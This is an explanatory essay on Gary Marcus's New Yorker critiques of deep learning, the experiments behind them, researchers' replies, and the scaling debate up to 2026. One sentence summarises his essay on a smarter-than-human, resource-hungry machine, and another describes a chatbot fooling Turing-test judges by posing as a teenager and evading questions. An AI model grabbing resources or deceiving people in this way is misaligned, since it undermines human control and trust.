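# Gary Marcus's New Yorker essays on deep learning and machine ethics, 2012 to 2014

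## What Marcus wrote and what he was answering

Between November 2012 and June 2014, Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology at New York University (NYU), wrote a series of short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) for The New Yorker's website. Two of them, both from November 2012, made the arguments people still associate with him. In "Is 'Deep Learning' a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?" he granted that deep learning, a technique the field was then excited about, was useful, but argued that it was only a small part of what an intelligent machine would need. In "Moral Machines" he argued that machines that act on their own, starting with driverless cars, would soon need ethics.

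Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers between input and output. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections. In 2012 the technique was growing from an unfashionable specialty into the best-known method in AI. Marcus did not build such systems for a living, but for about twenty years he had been arguing with people who did.

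### A psychologist of language

Marcus received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1993 under the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, with a thesis on rules and exceptions in word endings. His early research was on verb mistakes that small children make, such as "goed" for "went" or "breaked" for "broke". Children rarely hear such forms from adults. One explanation is that they have learned a rule (add -ed to the verb) and apply it too widely. A neural network contains no such rule but might make similar mistakes because of patterns in the words it trains on. Researchers therefore treated the mistakes as evidence about whether the mind uses rules or works more like a neural network.

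In *Deep Learning*, a long critique of the technique, Marcus (2018) cites his 1992 work with Pinker comparing children's errors with those of networks. He also cites a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from a few examples in two minutes. Both results contributed to the view he brought to The New Yorker, that people learn general rules from very little and that networks, as psychologists then built them, did not.

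He had set this out at length in a 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. As he retells it in his 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, the book sorted network models of the mind into those with parts that corresponded formally to rules operating on variables, and those without such parts, whose builders meant to do without rules altogether. Marcus argued that only the models with rule-like parts captured the facts, which were mostly about language. He also tried to show how neurons could build the machinery of rules. He objected to the idea that a network could dispense with rules, not to neural networks as such, though this is easy to miss in the later debate.

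### How a neural network learns

One example Marcus uses is a network that reads handwritten digits. Each input unit holds the brightness of one pixel. Connections run from the input units to a first hidden layer, then to a second, and so on to an output layer with ten units, one for each digit. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results and applies a simple function f to the total. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the incoming values and the w's are the weights. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest output.

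At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. The training program compares each answer with the label that a person has given the picture, and computes an error, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Back-propagation, the standard procedure, then works backward through the layers and finds how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

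new weight = old weight − (step size × change in error per unit change in the weight)

The process repeats with more pictures, perhaps millions of them, and nobody ever writes down what a 7 looks like. Yoshua Bengio, one of the technique's pioneers, makes the same point with pictures of sunsets in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016). He adds that memorizing the training pictures would be of little use, because the network needs to recognize sunsets that were not among them.

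Symbol manipulation, the older approach, means computing with explicit variables and rules that apply to any value, as algebra and ordinary software do. Marcus's example in the Nautilus essay is the equation x = y + 2. A program that contains this rule assigns a value to y, say 5, adds 2 and returns 7. It needs no examples, and it handles 5 million as easily as 5. A neural network can learn the same relation from pairs of numbers, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, by adjusting its weights until its outputs match. It then gives good answers for numbers like those it trained on, but it contains no explicit rule to add 2. Whether it also gives good answers for numbers far outside that range depends on how it is built and what it trained on.

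Marcus acknowledged that each approach suits some tasks better than others. He noted that nobody would write rules for recognizing speech anymore, or build a web browser by training a network on keystrokes and screen images.

### The autumn of 2012

Deep learning became famous among researchers through the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs labeled by people, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Programs had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed, and an answer counted as an error if none of the program's five guesses was right. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give the yearly results in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep network and got 16.4 percent, or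 15.3 percent with extra training data. The next team got 26.2 percent, no better than the best result of the year before.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the Toronto team's network, which had 60 million adjustable values and was trained on 1.3 million pictures. It was "convolutional", meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, so that a cat in the corner counts the same as a cat in the middle. Little of this was new in principle. Bengio credits the timing largely to graphics chips that made training about ten times faster and to the arrival of huge labeled data sets.

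Other researchers soon adopted deep learning. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 ImageNet challenge used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 the best error rate had fallen to 6.7 percent. According to Fortune, Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 in 2016.

The wider public heard about deep learning from John Markoff, a technology reporter at The New York Times. His story "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs", dated November 23, 2012, said that advances in pattern recognition offered the possibility of "machines that perform human activities like seeing, listening and thinking". *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) records that the story ran on the front page. It was published by IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Yann LeCun, one of the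 field's leaders, had organized a summer school.

One of his examples was an image system at Google. The story's figures were 16,000 computers, 14 million pictures, 20,000 kinds of object and 15.8 percent accuracy. Most of these match the team's paper, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. It gives the same accuracy and roughly the same number of pictures, and puts the number of categories at about 22,000 in its results and 20,000 in its conclusion. But the team used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, not 16,000 computers. The same mistake had appeared in the headline of an earlier Markoff story, from June 2012. History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity* preserves that headline, "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000".

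How impressive was 15.8 percent? The best earlier result on the same collection was 9.3 percent, and random guessing would score below 0.005 percent, so it was a large advance. It also meant that the system was wrong about five times in six. (The contest used 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses, so its figures are not comparable.)

A different part of the project caught the public's attention. Le and colleagues first trained their network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then looked for single units that responded to particular things. One unit told faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, and another did the same for cats with about 75 percent. Answering "no" every time would have scored 64.8 percent on either test. It was a real and new finding that a network could form a rough cat detector without being told what a cat was, but this is some distance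 from thinking. Marcus (2015) made that complaint about this system in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, arguing that detecting a cat that faces the camera, after 10 million frames, is a long way from understanding what a cat is.

### The essays

Marcus's reply to the Times appeared on November 25, two days after the date of Markoff's story. By then he was writing regularly for The New Yorker's site. He told PBS in an interview that he liked being able to take up the deep questions of a science and address the scientists themselves while helping the public follow. He thought most such questions could be explained in 1,500 words, though "not really answered". That description fits the essays fairly well. They are quick, argumentative and tied to the news, and several are replies to other people.

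The main ones on AI are these:

- "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious Theory of Mind" (November 15, 2012) is a hostile review of a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), a blog post from the same day, quotes its central charge: Kurzweil promised to reverse engineer the brain and reverse engineered his own companies' computer systems instead.
- "Moral Machines" (November 2012) makes the case for machine ethics, with a driverless car in a dilemma as its example.
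- "Is 'Deep Learning' a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?" (November 25, 2012) welcomes deep learning and lists things it could not yet do, such as represent cause and effect.
- "Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?" (August 2013) is about questions nobody has asked before. Slashdot's *Why Computers Still Don't Understand People* quotes the best of them, whether an alligator can run the hundred-meter hurdles. Typed into Google, it brought up a university track team.
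- "Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence" (October 2013) considers a smarter-than-human machine that is hungry for resources. Marcus expected such machines before the end of the century, as the blog 33rd Square reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2013).
- "Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again" (January 2014) takes the Times to task for its coverage.
- "What Comes After the Turing Test?" (2014), from June, dismisses a chatbot's supposed success at passing for human and proposes a harder test.

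Marcus also wrote at least two essays with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis: "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything" (May 6, 2013) and "Do We Really Need to Learn to Code?" (June 7, 2014). Davis lists both in *Writings for a general audience*.

Only the Turing test essay led to something practical. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in conversation. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodging their questions. Marcus proposed testing instead whether a program could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Russia invaded Crimea. He describes what followed in *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2017). Francesca Rossi, then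 president of the main international AI conference organization, read the essay and offered to help, and in January 2015 about 50 researchers met in Texas to plan a set of new tests.

In the PBS interview, Marcus said that robots able to do almost anything as well as people would come, perhaps in 50 or 100 years. He objected to people who thought the hard part was nearly over.

### The complaint about the press

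He made that objection most directly in January 2014, in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, a New Yorker essay that the Association for Psychological Science republished in part. The essay opens with a list of complaints about the Times's coverage. In a little over a year, the paper had run the front-page story on deep learning, an article on the new use of IBM's question-answering system Watson in cooking, and an upbeat post about quantum computing. Now it had run another front-page story by Markoff, this time on "brainlike computers", in which he wrote that machines able to learn from their mistakes were "about to turn the digital world on its head".

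Marcus overstated his case a little when he began by saying that, according to the Times, true AI was "just around the corner". Neither of the sentences he quoted from Markoff goes that far, and the 2012 story described only a possibility. His criticism of the newer story was stronger. Researchers had been using back-propagation to train networks to learn from their mistakes for decades, so this ability hardly marked a new age.

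Marcus wrote that AI programmers kept looking for a single powerful mechanism that would extract everything from statistical data, whether it was deep learning, brain-inspired chips or quantum computing. He compared them to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who in the 1950s tried to explain all human thought by association. Cognitive psychology, Marcus's own field, developed in reaction to that idea, and he plainly thought AI programmers were repeating the same error. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove anything about neural networks, because a theory that fails to explain human minds can still describe a good way to build a machine.

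In a passage that the blog Afflictor reprinted as *Deep Learning Has Been Applied To Language Understanding*, Marcus called deep learning and brain-inspired chips "genuinely exciting." He said it was unclear whether they would lead to human-level AI, and his main doubt was about language.

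## The argument that deep learning is only part of intelligence

In his 2012 essay, Marcus granted that deep learning had brought real advances in recognizing syllables and images. He called it "important work, with immediate practical applications", in a passage he quotes at length in his 2018 Nautilus essay. But he objected to treating it as a route to general intelligence. Recognizing a syllable or a cat means sorting an input into one of a fixed set of categories, and he thought much of human thinking is not this kind of sorting.

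### Four gaps

Marcus's first objection was that deep learning systems "lack ways of representing causal relationships", such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. A network trained on medical records can learn that flu and fever go together. But that association doesn't show that curing the flu will end the fever, while cooling the patient won't cure the flu. His 2018 critique of deep learning adds the example of height and vocabulary, which rise together because children grow while they learn words, though learning words doesn't make them taller. A system that has learned only the correlation will go wrong when someone asks what would happen if one of the two changed.

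He also expected deep learning to have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to", a concern that went back to his own research. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) discusses a network that Geoffrey Hinton, later a co-author of the Toronto team's ImageNet paper, built in 1986 to learn family relationships. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts about two families, and it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. But each person had a separate unit, so a newcomer to the family would need a new, untrained one. A person who is told that Cain's sibling is Abel knows at once that Abel's sibling is Cain. Marcus argued that Hinton's network could not make this inference for new people, because it had not learned the general fact that siblinghood runs both ways. Hinton hadn't tested such cases, so Marcus based his argument on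 how the training works.

Marcus saw logical inference as another gap in deep learning. In Nautilus he gives an example with made-up words: if plonk implies queegle, and queegle is not true, then plonk is not true. The inference depends only on the form of the sentences, so readers can follow it without knowing what a plonk is. A network that has learned associations between particular things has no associations with plonk to draw on.

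Finally, deep learning was a long way from using background knowledge, such as what a thing is for and how people usually use it. The 2018 critique takes examples from a review that Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. People can answer by combining things they know from elsewhere, without training on shirts or pins. In 2018 Marcus knew of nobody who had tried such questions with deep learning.

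Of Marcus's four remarks, only the one about causes is a flat statement that something is missing. He hedged the other three ("likely to face challenges", "no obvious ways"), and all four describe the techniques of 2012. He did not say that no neural network could ever do these things.

The essay calls deep learning "a better ladder" and adds that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Marcus was still using the line in 2023, in the slides for a talk, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, where he explains the moon as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Each ladder may be taller than the last, but that is no evidence that ladders are the right kind of thing for reaching the moon. Falling error rates on ImageNet would therefore not have answered his argument.

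The image alone can't show that intelligence is like the moon rather than a high roof that a tall enough ladder can reach. Marcus needed evidence of a difficulty that more of the same methods would not remove. He thought an experiment he had run fifteen years earlier provided it.

### The even-number experiment

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. The digits of a four-digit binary number stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 6 is 0110 and 15 is 1111. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. Each digit had its own input unit and its own output unit, with a layer of hidden units between them, and the correct output was always the same as the input. But Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. With the numbers he uses in the 2018 critique, the results look like this:

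| Number | Input | Network's output | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | 1100 (12) | Yes |
| 6 | 0110 | 0110 (6) | No |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 (14) | No |
| 15 | 1111 | 1110 (14) | No |

The network copied even numbers that were not in its training data, so it had done more than memorize. It failed on odd numbers, always changing the last digit to 0.

The networks in the 1998 paper were larger, with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When Marcus trained one on all 1,024 possible inputs, it mastered the task. So a network of this size could represent the copying function in its weights, but it didn't learn it from the even numbers alone.

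The reason lies in the arithmetic of back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts the weights. For any connection, the adjustment has this form:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the unit the connection starts from

The learning rate is the step size. The last input unit's activation was 0 in every training example. Each weight change is multiplied by the input unit's activation, so this unit's connections kept their initial random weights throughout training.

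The last output unit learned to give roughly 0 whatever the input, because its correct answer was 0 in every training example and training pushed its output down whenever it was above 0. When the network is given the number 15, the other three output units copy their digits but the last gives 0, so the network answers 14 instead of 15.

One might hope that the last output unit would pick up the idea of copying from its neighbors. It can't, because of how the procedure calculates its error signal:

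error signal = (correct output − actual output) × actual output × (1 − actual output)

Every term in the formula refers to that one output unit, so nothing in it depends on what the other output units have learned. Marcus called this property, together with the frozen input connections, "training independence". The network learns a separate task for each digit rather than a single task of copying, and the examples for the last digit all have the answer 0.

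This is also why more layers didn't help. Marcus tried more hidden units, more hidden layers, other learning rates and other orders of examples, and the result stayed the same. Extra layers let a network combine the digits in more elaborate ways, but each output unit still has its own connections from the last hidden layer, and training still adjusts those connections by that unit's own errors.

Training a network on both values of the neglected digit did not help either. In one variation, Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, so that every unit had taken both values. He then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, and it failed to reverse the odd ones. He found the same failure with words. A network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

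### How much the experiment shows

Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer is not wrong in any absolute sense. Both "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0" fit the training examples. He showed that people and these networks arrive at different rules when more than one fits equally well. His evidence about people on this task came only from informal testing of adults, though it is hard to imagine a formal test giving a different result.

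The result also depends on how the numbers are encoded as input. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book, Marcus describes a network with one output unit and one input unit that represents the entire number. The network has only one weight to learn, and once that weight is 1, it copies every number, odd or even, whether or not it appeared in training. Marcus considered this consistent with his view. He said that such a network implements a rule, because its structure forces it to treat all values alike.

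That reply is consistent, but it makes his position hard to refute. If a network generalizes as people do, he can answer that it contains a hidden rule. He did say that a network would count against his position if it matched human performance and its workings did not correspond to any reasonable system of symbols. But he acknowledged that in practice it's very hard to show that no such correspondence exists.

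Convolution, the technique in the Toronto network, fixes the even-number problem. The weights are the same at every position, so what the network learns from the first few digits also applies to the last. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) reran the experiment with five-digit numbers in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. Across 100 runs, an ordinary network got 12 percent of the odd numbers right, presumably because of lucky starting weights, and a convolutional one got 100 percent.

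They then took the made-up words from Marcus's infant experiment and trained networks to tell patterns like "ga ti ga" from ones like "ga ti ti". On new words, an ordinary network scored 45 percent, no better than guessing, while a network that shared its weights across words scored 100 percent.

Marcus had already conceded in 2018 that convolution solves this kind of problem, but he denied that the solution was general. He seems right on both points. Mitchell and Bowers had to work out beforehand which changes should make no difference, such as moving a digit or swapping one word for another, and build that knowledge into the network. They describe shared weights and algebra-like rules as two ways of meeting the same requirement, a more conciliatory view than either side usually offers.

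Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, found four ways to solve the puzzle. They called one of them, swapping the codes for 0 and 1, a "cheap hack". But they disagreed with the many readers who had ridiculed the task. Training examples usually vary in some respects and stay constant in others, and Mitchell and colleagues argued that machine learning constantly involves new cases that vary in respects where the examples did not.

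### Learning from a definition

In 2018 Marcus made the same point about everyday thinking with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads this definition can work out whether they have a schmister, whether their best friend has one, and that their parents probably no longer do.

The definition can be written as a rule: x is a schmister of y if x is a sister of y and x's age is between 10 and 21. The variables x and y can stand for anybody. To use the rule, a person combines two ideas they already have, in the way the definition specifies, and applies the result to families not mentioned in it. One example is enough to learn the definition, and most people could learn it without any.

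Back-propagation has no step at which a teacher can supply a definition. A network of the kind Marcus had in mind would need a large set of pairs of people, each labeled as schmisters or not, and it would learn the age limits only as precisely as the examples showed them. He wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". The word "currently" limits his claim to the systems he was describing, which took in labeled examples and not instructions in words.

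### From four gaps to ten concerns

The schmister example comes from the first of ten concerns in the 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Several of the ten expand on gaps Marcus identified in 2012. He still lists causation, open-ended inference and the use of prior knowledge, and he now presents the difficulty with abstract ideas as a need for too much data. At the end of the paper, he quotes the 2012 passage and judges that many of its concerns remain valid.

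The newer concerns draw on what researchers had since learned by trying to break working systems. When a team at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the video game Breakout, a program that had learned the game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75 to 36 percent. Other researchers found that a program could mistake a lightly defaced stop sign for a speed limit sign.

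Marcus saw many of these failures as versions of the even-number problem, in which networks do well close to their training examples and begin to fail further out. This explanation is convincing for Breakout and the reading test. It explains less about some of his other complaints, such as that nobody can tell how a network reached its answer. That would be a problem for a doctor using the network even if it always generalized correctly.

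### Hybrid AI

Marcus proposed combining deep learning with other methods. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the most powerful AI systems used deep learning as "just one element in a very complicated ensemble of techniques". The other techniques ranged from Bayesian inference, a statistical method for revising beliefs based on evidence, to deductive reasoning. He later mainly emphasized symbol manipulation. Researchers call the combination of symbol manipulation and neural networks hybrid or neurosymbolic AI.

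The case for combining symbolic rules with neural networks is that each has a strength the other lacks. A rule applies to every value of a variable, but it doesn't explain how a machine could learn it. Neural networks learn well from large amounts of data, but Marcus thought they could not reliably extend what they learn to every case. He admitted that purely symbolic systems had often been brittle, but pointed out that researchers built most of them when data and computing power were scarce.

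Marcus sets out the plan most fully in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wants a hybrid design, a large store of partly abstract and causal knowledge, methods for reasoning with that knowledge, and what he calls cognitive models. A cognitive model is an internal record of who and what is present in a situation, which the system updates as things change.

In one example of what he thought was missing, Marcus gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a short text about someone who had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaners and had yet to pick them up. Asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house." It correctly named a place, but it had not kept track of where the clothes were. In a system of the kind Marcus proposed, a network might process the text, store the location of the clothes as an explicit entry, and keep that entry unchanged until somebody moved them.

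He could point to hybrids that already worked. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, searches an explicit tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to estimate how good each position is. It plays worse with the networks alone. Google Search combined language networks with a database of facts stored as a graph. Marcus and Pinker had already proposed a hybrid account of English verbs in 1992, with a rule for regular past tenses and a network-like memory for irregular ones.

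These examples show that combining the two approaches can work very well, but not that general intelligence requires it. The category of combined systems could also become too wide, since every neural network runs on ordinary software and so has symbols in it somewhere, as Marcus notes. His proposal has a definite meaning only when it refers to systems that reason with explicit variables and rules. He was "fairly confident" that robust intelligence would need some such combination, but unsure whether deep learning would remain the part that learns.

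### A replacement for the Turing test

Marcus also wanted a way to tell whether a machine had closed the gaps. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in June 2014, he complained in a radio interview, published by WKNO FM (2014), that the test was "kind of a gullibility test". He proposed instead that a machine answer questions about a video, such as an episode of the television drama *Breaking Bad*.

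In the New Yorker essay, as he quotes it in Scientific American, Marcus gives a sample question about Breaking Bad, asking why Walter White considered having Jesse killed. The dialogue may not state the answer, so a viewer has to work it out from what each man knows and wants, and from what the killing would prevent. This requires causal understanding, inference and background knowledge. Joking or changing the subject, which served Goostman well, would not count as an answer.

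The researchers who met in Texas the next year settled on a competition with several events. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Davis had helped to develop. It uses sentences that are ambiguous to anyone without common sense. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a program must decide whether "it" refers to the ball or the table. In 2016 four programs attempted 60 such questions. The best got 58 percent right, and researchers regarded 90 percent as a pass.

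### Insufficient, stalling or useless

In his 2012 essay, Marcus argued that deep learning is insufficient on its own, and he repeated the claim in 2018, when he called deep learning "not a panacea". People who argue about Marcus often confuse this claim with two others, that deep learning will stall and that it is useless.

Marcus later suggested that progress would stall. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus (2016) said that the field was "headed in the wrong direction" and had reached a local maximum, like a climber at the top of a foothill who has to go down before going higher. He thought another "AI winter", a period when interest and money dry up, might follow if the products remained untrustworthy. In the 2018 critique he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that he had anticipated much the same in 2012, but the passages he quotes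 from the 2012 essay list missing abilities and don't predict a slowdown.

Evidence can count against one of these claims without counting against the other. Continued progress is evidence against a wall, but it does not by itself show that deep learning is enough, because a method can improve for decades and still fall short. If progress stalled, that would not prove that symbols were the solution, because the field might have run short of data or money.

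Marcus denied that deep learning was useless. When Yann LeCun said in 2018 that Marcus hated deep learning, Marcus replied in Nautilus that he had used it at his own company, expected to use it again, and "would be crazy to ignore it."

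## The replies from deep learning researchers and the record to 2026

LeCun and Marcus debated at NYU in October 2017. Marcus published his long critique on January 2, 2018, and the first reply came within a day. Most of the exchange took place on Twitter, and Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) records it.

### The replies of 2018

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who had chaired NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, called the paper a "disappointing article" in a series of ten tweets. His main objection was that "DL learns representations as well as mappings". A mapping takes an input to an output, such as a French sentence to an English one. A representation is the internal code that a network learns, held in the values of its hidden units. Dietterich gave the example of translation, in which a network encodes the source sentence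 in an internal form and generates the translation from that form. He wrote that this worked "better than anything GOFAI ever produced", using the abbreviation for "good old-fashioned AI", or symbolic AI.

That was a fair reply to anyone who thought networks only matched inputs to labels, but it doesn't answer the objection raised by the even-number experiment. Marcus's networks also had hidden units, and therefore representations of a sort, yet they still failed on odd numbers.

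Dietterich also described deep learning as a new style of programming whose users were still working out the reusable parts. Convolution and various kinds of memory unit were among these parts. On this view, many of the limits Marcus listed existed because nobody had yet invented the parts needed to overcome them.

LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, wrote, "Tom is exactly right." He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero".

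Supervised learning means training on labeled examples, as in the ImageNet contest. In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of a text or picture and the network predicts the missing part, so nobody has to label anything. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain that this gives the network more information to learn from. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories that is about 10 bits per picture, and the picture contains far more.

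LeCun had a point here. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting what comes next in vast amounts of text. In his argument about the word "schmister," Marcus assumed a network that needs labeled pairs of people, but a chatbot can use the word's written definition.

### Reasoning with vectors

The three Turing Award winners also proposed how a network might reason without symbolic rules. In a symbolic program, the symbol for Tuesday has no inner structure, and its meaning lies in its links to other symbols. A network represents Tuesday as a vector, a list of numbers that records the activity of many units, and Thursday as a similar vector. Similar vectors have similar effects on later layers, so what the network learns about Tuesday carries over to Thursday. Bengio and colleagues suggested that people mostly reason this way, by quick analogy, and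 that step-by-step logic developed much later.

They also describe attention, the device at the heart of modern language models. Each position in a text has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network measures how well the query at one position matches the keys at the other positions, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. It then uses them as weights to mix the values:

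output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Here the v's are the value vectors and the a's are the weights. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the network has in effect copied one value to a new place. It can do this for any value, which is close to what a variable does in algebra. The networks that failed to complete "a blicket is a" had no such mechanism.

In the lecture, the three men conceded a good deal to Marcus. They said larger networks and more data would improve existing systems, but deep learning had "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome. Networks needed far more examples than people do, performed worse when new cases differed from the training data, and were better at perception than at tasks requiring a deliberate series of steps. The three also adopted symbolic AI's old goal of handling abstract variables, but they wanted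 networks to do this by working with vectors, while Marcus wanted to add explicit symbolic machinery.

### Who said it first

This agreement led to a dispute over credit. Bengio had said that deep learning needed to be extended to reasoning, causality and exploring the world. Marcus posted the remark on Twitter and added that he had been saying much the same in The New Yorker since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, answered, "Saying it louder ≠ saying it first." He thought nobody could claim credit for distinguishing reasoning from pattern recognition. In another exchange, LeCun told Marcus that anyone was free to criticize, but that credit for solving a problem required proposing a solution.

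The dates give Marcus only a weak claim to have anticipated deep learning researchers. His 2012 essay preceded the 2015 review in Nature in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. But in 1990, before Marcus had his doctorate, Hinton had edited a journal issue on joining neural networks with symbols. Marcus describes that issue himself in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022).

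The complaint was also awkward for the people who made it. If everyone in the field knew that deep learning couldn't yet reason, then Marcus had described the technology correctly to a public that needed to be told.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The 2022 essay made the argument much more public. In it, Marcus criticized scaling, the strategy of making networks larger and training them on more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws", regular improvements in language models as they grew. Marcus objected that these laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He also pointed out that they were only observed trends and could end, as the long trend of improvement in computer chips had begun to slow. He added that "we may already be running into scaling limits", citing work at DeepMind and Google in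 which larger models were more fluent but made less progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

His best evidence was a contest in the computer game NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game, so players can't memorize the layout. In December 2021 a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

The essay's timing was unlucky, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ridiculed it a month later, after the image generator DALL-E came out, and GPT-4 followed within a year. Scott Alexander replied more seriously in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). For about ten years, people had expected the gains from larger networks to run out, but the gains had continued. Marcus accepted that each GPT model was better than the one before, so Alexander asked why the improvement should stop before human level.

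Marcus often published examples of tasks that AI models had failed, which didn't help his case because newer models kept getting them right. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a blog post from early 2025, describes one example. Marcus had asked a chatbot for a table of American states with their populations and incomes. GPT-4o left out several states. OpenAI's newer o1 model listed all 50 and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had reported.

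Marcus has defended the essay at least twice. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he called it "right on the money" and said he would have changed little except the examples and, slightly, the title. In his 2025 defense, *Five ways in which the last 3 months…*, he wrote that the key claim was about pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same kind of model. He added that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was by then saying almost the same thing. Companies had also turned to models that spend longer working on each answer, which he took as confirmation that the field had needed new techniques. The models still made things up and made reasoning errors. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, would work.

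In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) draws the opposite lesson from much the same events. He counts at least three "walls" in the headlines: Marcus's in 2022, another in late 2024, when reports suggested that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and a third after the disappointing release of GPT-5. He argues that any single idea in AI improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but overall progress stays rapid because researchers move on to the next idea. The 2024 wall, for example, roughly coincided with the release of o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step and learn partly from rewards for correct results.

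Marcus and Lovely hardly disagree about what happened. But a reasoning model is still a deep neural network, and Marcus's title was about deep learning in general. His narrower claim, that one recipe would not be enough, has held up much better than the broader one in his title.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 AI began to produce mathematics that was hard to dismiss as pattern matching on familiar examples. Willison (2026) quotes Donald Knuth, a founder of computer science, who in March had just learned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks. Knuth called it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

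The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* by supposing that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, or about one in 14 near one million. Under the hypothesis, the real count of primes up to n differs from the count these odds would give by not much more than √n.

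Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an altered version, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

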